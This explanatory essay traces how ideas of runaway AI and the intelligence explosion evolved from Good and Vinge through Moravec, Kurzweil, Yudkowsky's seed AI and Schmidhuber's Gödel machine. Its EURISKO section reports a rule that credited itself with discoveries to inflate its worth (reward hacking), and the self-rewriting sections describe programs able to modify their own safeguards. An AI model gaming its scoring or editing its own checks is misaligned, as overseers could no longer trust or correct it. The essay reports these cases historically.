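# How the imagined mechanisms of runaway AI changed between 1990 and 2024

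## What is runaway AI, and what would have to drive it?

Runaway AI is the idea that artificial intelligence could improve itself or its successors so quickly that people could no longer follow or steer the process. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

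The idea of runaway AI is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described an intelligence explosion in 1959 and gave it that name in 1965. Since then the expected result has stayed much the same, but the supposed cause has changed several times. Between 1990 and 2024, people who expected a runaway pointed to faster chips, programs that rewrite themselves, idle hardware, ever larger training runs and finally automated research. Each of these is a way to complete a short argument that Good made.

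### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

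Good's argument describes a single act of design, but an intelligence explosion requires that act to be repeated many times. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes the repetition explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research and at everything else. Good's premises don't guarantee that this continues. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rewrote the argument as numbered premises in *The Singularity* and showed that it depends on an assumption he named the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

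Chalmers thinks this is the best point for an opponent to attack. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. The returns may also shrink, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next and 2.5% in the one after. In that last case, every machine builds a better one and the loop never stops, but the total gain levels off at about 21%. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because a loop of machines building better machines doesn't necessarily produce an explosion.

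Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned this into a question about investment. If an AI uses its thinking to improve its own thinking, how much extra thinking does it get back? If the returns are poor, the result is a "fizzle", where millions of copies of a mathematician as good as John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one. Middling returns give "combustion", where AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, giving people some chance to react. With high returns, the first system able to sustain them gets far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky argued for this last outcome, but the three-way split is also useful to people who reject it, because it makes the disagreement about how large the returns are.

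### What Good left open

Good did not say what the machine would improve. "Better machines" could mean better programs or better hardware, and better hardware might only be faster. Chalmers separates an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed, and points out that either could in principle happen without the other. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report an objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a dog would still lose at chess to a decent human player, however much its thinking was sped up. The pace also depends on whether the hardware or the software improves. Chan and colleagues observe that a better program can go back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually have to wait years for factories and construction.

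It is also unclear who does the improving. Good's machine already surpasses every human, so it can work alone, but a feedback loop could begin much earlier, with AI doing part of the work and people doing the rest. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making searches 10% faster when its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on them. The company then saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvements arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is no cause for concern. Bostrom was interested in what he called the crossover, the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Later writers disagree about where the crossover lies, and about whether the "system" is a program, a company or the world economy.

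The loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, is generally called recursive self-improvement. In older texts the term mostly refers to one program editing itself, and in newer ones to a company's whole research process. Ord uses it broadly enough to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon dwindle, so recursive self-improvement in this sense can be well under way with no sign of an explosion.

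The speed of a runaway also depends on how long each round takes. Ord estimates that a round might take seconds when an AI redesigns the software wrapped around it, and decades when the task is to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technique. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the same return per round would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

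Finally, obstacles may slow AI's improvement. Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as the effort going into making a system smarter ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of doing so ("recalcitrance"). As the reading-group guide notes, this is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without assumptions about how effort and difficulty will change. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply once AI reached human level, and difficulty probably to fall, so he thought an abrupt transition was likely. The guide disputes this argument. Chan and colleagues list more concrete obstacles. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some research tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

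### When growth feeds on growth

A single equation captures much of this dispute:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent p expresses how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. (Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that Chan and colleagues use for a different quantity.)

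The threshold is p = 1, and the reason takes only a line or two. Each doubling of A has twice as much ground to cover as the one before it. Meanwhile the speed has gone up by a factor of 2^p. If p is exactly 1 the two effects cancel, and every doubling takes equally long, as with money at compound interest. If p is above 1 the speed wins, and each doubling is shorter than the last. Below 1, the distance wins. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

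| p | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | about 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | about 40 months |

After one year, nobody could tell these three worlds apart by their doubling times. In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. Doubling times that shrink at that rate have a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit within about 41 months. On a graph, the curve turns vertical at that point.

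In the top row, where p = 0.5, AI does help to build better AI, and capability rises by a larger amount each year than the year before. But each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth does not run away. Evidence that AI is useful in AI research therefore does not settle whether an explosion will follow.

No real process would follow the p = 1.5 curve to the end. By the eighteenth doubling, capability would need to double in about a day, and soon afterwards in less time than it takes to run an experiment. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Proponents claim only that the curve might describe an important part of the growth before a limit flattens it. That limit might come from the physics of chips, the best algorithms possible within a given approach, or a lack of training data. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near what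 physics permits, which would leave room for a very large rise. Ord warns that an explosion could stall far below the physical limit.

Another difficulty is that p depends on the choice of A. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and on the underlying scale, which tracks the odds of beating a given opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. The same progress therefore corresponds to p = 0 on the first scale and p = 1 on the second. Anyone who infers an explosion, or the absence of one, from a chart of AI progress needs to explain why the chart has the right vertical axis.

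The equation also treats progress as smooth, although AI systems arrive in generations. Economists prefer a version with separate terms for the number of researchers and the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

### Speed and timing

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months, and slow if it lasts years or more. Writers draw these lines in different places and have sometimes misunderstood one another as a result. Bostrom called a takeoff fast only if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed an economic test, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first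 doubles within a single year, though even a slow takeoff of this kind would be startling to live through.

Gradual progress can also be fast. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Progress in the model involves no sudden jump, and this takeoff counts as slow by the definition above and as moderate by Bostrom's.

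The speed of takeoff is a separate question from its timing, the date at which it begins. Everitt and colleagues review the two under separate headings, and people have held most of the possible combinations of views on them. Chalmers, for example, would have been surprised in 2010 to see human-level AI within three decades, yet did not think it unreasonable that superintelligence would follow the first smarter-than-human system within years. In a passage that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reprints in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but its failure is little evidence of how quickly events would move once such a machine existed. The early arrival of capable AI is likewise not by itself evidence that takeoff will be fast.

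### Three tests

The record up to December 2026 makes it possible to put three questions to each proposed mechanism.

1. Did its ingredient appear? Every mechanism needs something to exist, whether that is a chip of a certain speed, a program that can usefully edit its own code or a large stock of idle computers.
2. Did it drive AI progress as expected? An ingredient can turn up on schedule and matter little, or matter for reasons that nobody had given.
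3. Did it produce runaway growth? This requires doublings that become shorter because AI is doing the improving. Progress that companies buy by adding money and staff does not count, however quick it is.

A "no" to the last question is evidence against the mechanism if the loop closed and the gains died away. If the loop has never closed because the ingredient is still missing, the mechanism has not been tested.

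The candidates are these, each with the date of an early or influential statement:

- 1993: faster hardware. Vinge expected steadily improving computers to make greater-than-human intelligence possible, and progress to run away from there.
- 1998: machine workers. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers can do skilled human labour and output doubles in a matter of months.
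- 2001: self-rewriting software. Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI", a modest first program designed to understand and rewrite its own code.
- 2014: spare computing power, or hardware overhang. Bostrom considered how far a project might grow, once it had the right software, just by acquiring more machines.
- 2018: scaling. Everitt and colleagues noted that the computing power available for AI had been doubling every three to four months, and attention moved to what ever larger training runs could do.
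- 2023: automated AI research. In Davidson's model and the work that followed it, AI systems take over the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems.

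## What did futurists of the 1990s expect to set it off?

Faster hardware was only part of what Vinge proposed. At a NASA symposium in March 1993, he named four ways technology might produce something more intelligent than people. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces might join people to computers so closely that the combination counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. Vinge called the result the Singularity, and saw the number of routes as another reason to expect it.

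The routes are less independent than that suggests, because by Vinge's own account the first three depend largely on better hardware. He based his date mainly on how steadily hardware had been improving. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window still open in December 2026.

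Vinge argued for a runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads first. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would open a similar gap between themselves and people, and would use their speed partly to create their own successors.

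He also described how the world would look if he was wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex chip design, and runaway AI would never happen. The hardware prediction partly came true. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped climbing around 2005, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers kept adding computing power by putting more processors side by side.

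### Making people smarter

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so adding to a brain ought to be simpler than working out what a brain is and then building one. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

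One of Vinge's suggestions was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and from 1998 some tournaments did. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online event against teams that included grandmasters. Amplification works only while the person and the computer each have something the other lacks. As chess programs improved, human partners contributed less, and by the late 2010s they added little or nothing.

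Vinge saw the fastest progress in networks, and thought the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. He credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, with keeping the computers of the day running. The Internet grew enormously but did not become intelligent itself. It mattered to AI because it supplied the text from which language models learn. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had come closer to anticipating this in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). One of his milestones was a machine that could read almost any English text and absorb the contents, and he expected such a machine to improve very rapidly once it had access to the world's electronic databases.

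Brain interfaces have moved more slowly. Vinge wrote that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims. In 2023 a team in California gave a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke an implant that decoded 78 words a minute from a vocabulary of about a thousand, which is at most 13 bits per second. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024 and reported that he moved a cursor at about 8 bits per second. These devices restore lost abilities, and no implant has yet made a healthy person a better engineer. Vinge foresaw the difficulty, writing that tapping the optic nerve might yield a million bits per second, but only with a vast web of exactly placed electrodes, and that adding a new channel to the brain would be far harder.

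Biological enhancement got the least attention in the essay. By 2025 a few American companies were offering to rank embryos by predicted intelligence. Even if the predictions were good, a child needs about twenty years to become a researcher, so the loop would repeat only about once a generation. It might raise human ability a good deal over a century, but it could not compress years of progress into months. None of these three routes has produced runaway growth. For interfaces and biology, though, the ingredient itself is still missing, so this is little evidence of what would happen if it appeared.

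### Matching the brain

Futurists of the 1990s usually expected computer hardware to match the brain's computing power. The machines this made possible would then speed up further hardware improvements.

The first step required an estimate of the brain's computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose 1988 book had supplied Vinge's hardware curve, made one in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He started from the retina, which is accessible and fairly well understood. It detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by this estimate matching it takes 100 trillion instructions per second.

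Moravec's estimate extrapolated a long way from one small piece of tissue, and he looked for a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions per second, or one thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as unnatural as chess. The check is weak because any fraction from a tenth to a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

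Moravec's estimate had also risen, from 1 trillion operations per second in 1974 to 10 trillion in the mid-1980s, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The last tenfold rise came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Other people's estimates varied far more. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

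Forecasters could tolerate such errors because they expected computing power to grow exponentially. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec believed it was doing in the late 1990s, a tenfold mistake about the brain shifts the date by little more than three years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, estimated that reproducing what the brain does would take 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much in about 2023. Simulating every connection in detail would take about 10^19, but on Kurzweil's curve that thousandfold increase would delay the date by less than nine years.

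Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 trillion instructions per second before 2030, and machines suitable for humanlike robots to arrive in the 2020s. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, found that the price of computing was roughly in line with his extrapolation, at about $3 for a billion calculations per second where the curve implied about $1. In January 2025 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card that performs about 56 trillion calculations per second at ordinary 32-bit precision. This is just over half of Moravec's target if one of his instructions equals one calculation, but it exceeds the target on the conversion Grace used, which counts a calculation as more than two instructions.

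Moravec's prediction was good on speed, though the card is only part of a computer, but poor on memory. He thought a machine with the brain's processing power would also need its storage capacity, about 100 terabytes. The card has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less.

Kurzweil was wrong about the date, though the size of the shortfall depends on what counts as a calculation. At 32-bit precision, the same card falls short of 10^16 by a factor of about 180. AI programs can work with much less precise arithmetic, and Nvidia's highest figure, which uses the least precise, falls short by a factor of only about six.

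Computing power did drive later AI progress, much as Moravec argued. He blamed the field's slow start on its machines. From 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. He also expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge sets of examples, and their makers to copy the results into many smaller machines, which is close to how companies now train and distribute AI models. The moment when a cheap machine matches a brain has not mattered much. Nothing in particular happened when a $1,000 card came near Moravec's line, and the most capable systems of 2026 learned in data centres with many thousands of chips.

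### Letting machines design the chips

The second step is where the runaway was supposed to come from, and Solomonoff had worked it out eight years before Vinge's talk. His argument starts from a community of computer scientists whose work halves the cost of computing every four years. Suppose now that machines as capable as these scientists exist and somebody keeps buying more of them. Let c be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, with the original human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial scientists. Then

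dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, money turns into scientists at the going price. In the second, a community twice as large makes computing power per dollar grow at twice the rate. The constant A is set so that the human community alone produces one doubling every four years. Combining the two gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, and the equation reduces to the previous section's growth equation with p = 2. The community reaches infinite size in a finite time, even though spending never rises. If a year's spending would buy a second community at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. It takes 11 years with a tenth of that spending and about 21 with a hundredth.

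Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price kept halving for 40 years, they would cost $100 million in 2025, and spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, and expected a hundredfold growth in the scientific community instead. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving rather than hardware, and that finding one might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

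In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) reached a similar result by modelling knowledge instead of money. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers add it at a pace proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite in a finite time, again with p = 2. Moravec called the assumption that knowledge multiplies speed "surely too optimistic", because new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. To his surprise, much weaker assumptions still gave a singularity. A later version, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), used exponents only slightly above 1. With an exponent of 1.1, the singularity still occurs, but it takes ten times as long to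 arrive as with an exponent of 2.

These results show that equations can produce an explosion from few assumptions. But they depend on new knowledge continuing to arrive at a rate proportional to computing power. Hal Finney, a programmer who discussed the equations on a mailing list in 1999, thought this unlikely because he expected returns to diminish and some effort to be wasted on coordinating ever more computers and people.

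Kurzweil started from nearly the same assumptions but got no singularity. In his basic model, speed is proportional to knowledge and knowledge grows in proportion to speed, which yields a plain exponential. He then added the growing resources that the world devotes to computing, which makes the growth rate rise over time. Knowledge then grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil preferred this result because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite world. However, the extra acceleration comes from people spending more on computing, so it would not pass the third test.

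The shortest version of the loop is Yudkowsky's. In a message of November 1996, which Hanson (1996) quoted in order to dispute it, Yudkowsky reasoned that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research it will double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. A researcher who thinks twice as fast fits two subjective years into one calendar year. The first doubling therefore takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4. Four years after computer researchers reach human level, computer power "goes to infinity". (Ord credits this series to Solomonoff, whose essay contains the smoother equations above.)

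The series holds only if everything between one chip and the next speeds up along with the thinking. By the twentieth doubling, the researchers would have to design a new generation, build the equipment for it, manufacture it and put it to work, all in two minutes. A modern chip spends about three months passing through the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Experiments on materials run at the speed of physics and chemistry, however fast the experimenter thinks. Suppose that part of each two-year round consists of such work and cannot be shortened:

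| Doubling | Everything speeds up | 6 months are fixed | 18 months are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| Third | 6 months | 10.5 months | 19.5 months |
| Tenth | 34 hours | about 6 months | about 18 months |
| All ten together | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |

Without any AI researchers, ten doublings would take 20 years. If factory and laboratory work takes up three quarters of each two-year round, AI researchers whose thinking speed doubles every round would save only four years, and even infinitely fast thinkers would save only five. Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time if each round has a minimum length, however short, no matter how much is gained per round.

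Hanson also objected at the time that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument that the doubling time should be constant in subjective years. On the same list, Eugene Leitl (1996) rejected even the starting premise, saying that progress was already saturating and would soon hit the limits of printing circuits with light. His warning was premature, like similar ones in the 1970s, because chipmakers moved to shorter wavelengths and progress continued.

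Yudkowsky retreated too, telling the list in 1998 that the series illustrated positive feedback but did not describe a plausible situation. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, and doubted that chip progress would speed up tenfold. This thought experiment gives people better tools, whereas in the 1996 loop the engineers themselves become faster, so it weakens the analogy with past progress more than it weakens the loop.

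Computers do help to design computers. Moravec noted in 1998 that workstations had replaced chip designers' drafting boards, and that the time needed to bring a new generation of machines to market had fallen from two years to under nine months within about two decades. Google announced in 2021 that it was using a learning system to arrange the components of its AI chips, and in 2025 that another AI system, AlphaEvolve, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming chip. But the doublings have not become shorter. Moravec saw the doubling time shrink from two years to one, whereas Epoch AI, a research group, later found that the performance per dollar of graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021 doubled only about every two and a half years. Human engineers and factories still determine how fast chips improve, so Yudkowsky's loop has never closed, and the slowdown is evidence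 more about how hard chips are to improve than about what tireless artificial engineers could do.

### Doing without the factory, or without the theory

Two further technologies appealed to people in the 1990s because each promised to remove one of these obstacles.

Molecular nanotechnology would remove the need for factories. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects one molecule at a time and could also build more assemblers. Such machines might produce enormous amounts of computing hardware quickly and cheaply. Yudkowsky included a "fast-infrastructure technology" of this kind in his 1998 list of the assumptions behind a fast takeoff.

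Bostrom argued in the same year that nanotechnology and superintelligence would each lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to work out how to build assemblers. Assemblers would make it easy to exceed the brain's computing power, and he guessed that with so much hardware, researchers might develop the software within a few years. He did not expect nanotechnology alone to cause a singularity, because people would still have to design everything the assemblers made, and complex designs take time.

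Nobody has built a general assembler, so one half of Bostrom's claim remains untested. There is slight evidence for the other half, because AI can now predict and design the shapes of proteins, which are natural molecular machines. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for this kind of work. But new proteins still have to be made and tested in a laboratory, the kind of delay that assemblers were supposed to eliminate.

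Whole brain emulation would not require a theory of intelligence. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and connections, and run it. If the model is accurate enough, it should behave like the person whose brain was scanned, even if nobody understands why. Hanson explored the consequences in his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*. An upload, as he called such a copy, could be duplicated at will and would think faster on faster hardware. Uploads would supply the human-level computer researchers with whom Yudkowsky's series begins.

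In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap that split brain emulation into scanning the tissue, turning the scans into a model and running the model. Moravec's hardware estimate does not cover running the model. He allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron and noted that this was probably too little to simulate a real one, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His figure was for efficient programs that do the same job as whole clumps of neurons, and writing those requires an understanding of the brain that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

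Scanning is still far from capturing a human brain, which has some 86 billion neurons. In October 2024 an international consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and in April 2025 another project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A wiring diagram is also not enough. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, and in 2025 they still had no model that reproduced everything the worm does. Emulation therefore fails the first test. Capable AI arrived by another route, which, like emulation, turned out not to need a theory of intelligence.

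### The argument of 1998

By then the number of proposed causes was a problem, because someone who refuted one could always be offered another. Hanson tried to force a proper examination of Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he relates that he invited 34 people to comment on it, among them Good, Drexler, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did so, and Vinge replied. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky had posted his series. The list's members hoped to transform the human condition through technology.

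Hanson (1998) objected mainly to Vinge's timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI might appear and remake the world at some point in the next billion years, but Vinge expected it to appear within decades and remake the world within a few years after that. Hanson could find no support for this speed except the analogy with evolution, which he read as a claim that progress goes faster when processors do. He thought history counted against that claim, because human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that there might be a threshold, and that computers were still too small a share of the world's total thinking power for their growth to show.

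Yudkowsky defended explosive growth more firmly than Vinge did, so Hanson pressed him to say what would grow. Yudkowsky replied that he did not "know or care about" rapid growth of the world economy. He expected specific developments, such as a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson objected that machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic, so it was unclear what raw power meant. He argued that the important ability was solving real problems, and that its natural measure was the income such a thinker could earn. He said anyone who rejected this measure, or the use of economic growth to date the change, should propose a substitute.

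Hanson was right that a claim about speed needs a quantity and a unit of time, because without them no later observation could count against it. But his own measure could lag behind an AI's abilities, since an AI could become extremely capable some time before its work showed up in anyone's income.

Vinge would not commit to a single scenario, but he did rank the possibilities, in what he called a foolish bet. He put a very abrupt takeoff in finely distributed computer systems first. Second was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. This was a notable change of emphasis, since he had based his dates on the trend in computer hardware.

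Yudkowsky (1998) thought Vinge's idea was correct but "too abstract to be analyzed" as it stood. He thought people could argue about the future of chips, nanotechnology or brain enhancement, or about how a particular AI design would develop, but that arguments between competing analogies would never be settled. He already had his own design in mind, a program that would improve itself by rewriting its own code.

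## How was a program supposed to rewrite itself into superintelligence?

When Yudkowsky joined the 1998 discussion, one program had already rewritten parts of itself. Its author, the Stanford University computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had started with a program called AM, which recombined 115 concepts from set theory in search of interesting mathematics. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM arrived at arithmetic, prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture, but that after about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat decided that the rules of thumb he had written for sets no longer suited the numbers AM was now exploring, and he wanted a program that could find new rules for itself.

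### EURISKO

The result was EURISKO, which Lenat began in 1976. It stored each concept as a set of labelled slots, one of which held a number up to 1,000 for the concept's worth. It stored its rules in the same way, so a rule for improving concepts could also be applied to rules. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, gives an example. One rule recommended generalising anything that had often worked, and EURISKO applied it to another rule, H12, by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version was useless, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote a rule against making that kind of change.

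EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, and the program simulated some 10,000 battles and drew design rules from the results. Most human players brought about 20 large ships to the 1981 national championship. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982.

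Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for this and EURISKO 40%. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones. He also wrote that the program had mostly found loopholes in the game, which had little bearing on real naval design.

EURISKO also found a loophole in its own scoring. A newly created rule, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever EURISKO made a highly valued conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Researchers now call this reward hacking. It was hard to prevent, because rules that could change any of EURISKO's code could also change any safeguard. Lenat finally set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

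EURISKO stalled because most changes to a program break it. Lenat had let it edit the code that controlled its own operation, which "always resulted in bugs". He concluded that AM had done well because its definitions were a few lines of Lisp, a programming language close to mathematics, so a small change to one sensible definition often produced another. EURISKO's rules at first contained passages of about 60 lines, and small changes to these almost always produced rubbish. Lenat spent years dividing the rules into smaller slots, until the average passage was three lines long and useful new rules began to appear. EURISKO proposed some of the slots, but it still depended on people to provide a language in which improvements were easy to find. Even then, it found no powerful new rule specific to elementary mathematics in 500 hours of work on the subject. In 1984 Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project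 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky thought a better design could go much further. In essays written between 2000 and 2007, he worked out his idea of a seed AI. According to the *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a website he later founded, such a program would rewrite itself without human help and might reach or pass the human level after many rounds.

According to Foom, an online magazine about AI, people had long supposed that a machine made of source code could modify itself much more easily than a creature made of cells could. A program can copy itself, change a line and compare the two versions. Yudkowsky added that people have a large brain area for vision but none for code. A seed AI could have something like a sense for programs, and might notice a clumsy algorithm as easily as a person notices a crooked picture.

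Access to its own code is not enough for a program to keep improving itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a 2015 review of the field by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster. If it is run on its own code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing at all. The gains run out because the program, though faster, still applies the same fixed set of techniques.

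A seed AI was supposed to escape this by understanding its own design. Yudkowsky used the word "insight" for new knowledge that greatly increases a system's ability to find improvements. A program that knew why each of its parts was there could invent tricks its programmers had never thought of. One improvement would lead to another, in what he called a cascade, and some would improve the process that had produced them, in what he called a cycle.

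Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, g further improvements of the same size. If g is 0.5, the first improvement leads to a total of two, including itself. If g is 0.9, the total is ten, and if g is 0.99, it is a hundred. At the threshold, where g is 1, the total has no limit, as in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor. A program just below the threshold and one just above it might look almost identical, so a long history of disappointing programs would not rule out a sudden success.

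Nobody knew where the threshold was, or how to give a program insight. Yudkowsky later said that EURISKO had lacked insight, but this did not explain how to build a program that had it. The Singularity Institute, which he co-founded in 2000 to build a seed AI, never built one.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, described self-rewriting precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts with a machine that receives rewards r at each step of a life lasting until time T. Its goal is to maximise the expected total from now on:

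u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The machine then works as follows.

1. A problem solver deals with the outside world as well as it can. Any existing learning algorithm will do.
2. A proof searcher runs alongside it. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment and the machine's entire starting program, including the searcher itself.
3. The searcher generates candidate rewrites of the program, together with proofs about them. It is looking for a proof that u is higher if the machine makes the rewrite now than if it leaves the program as it is.
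4. As soon as it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

In the third step, the proof has to show that making the rewrite now is better than leaving the program alone while the searcher looks for something better. It also has to account for every later rewrite that this one would lead to, since those affect future rewards. Schmidhuber concluded that any change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its original method of search, so it cannot get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

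The difficulty is finding the first proof. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If the programming language has 64 instructions and the right proof-writing program is 50 instructions long, that program gets 1/64^50 of the time, so the search takes roughly 10^90 times as long as running the program alone. Under Schmidhuber's theorem, this search is optimal in its order of complexity, because the factor stays the same however hard the problem is. He pointed out that the machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow one to find the proof for that replacement.

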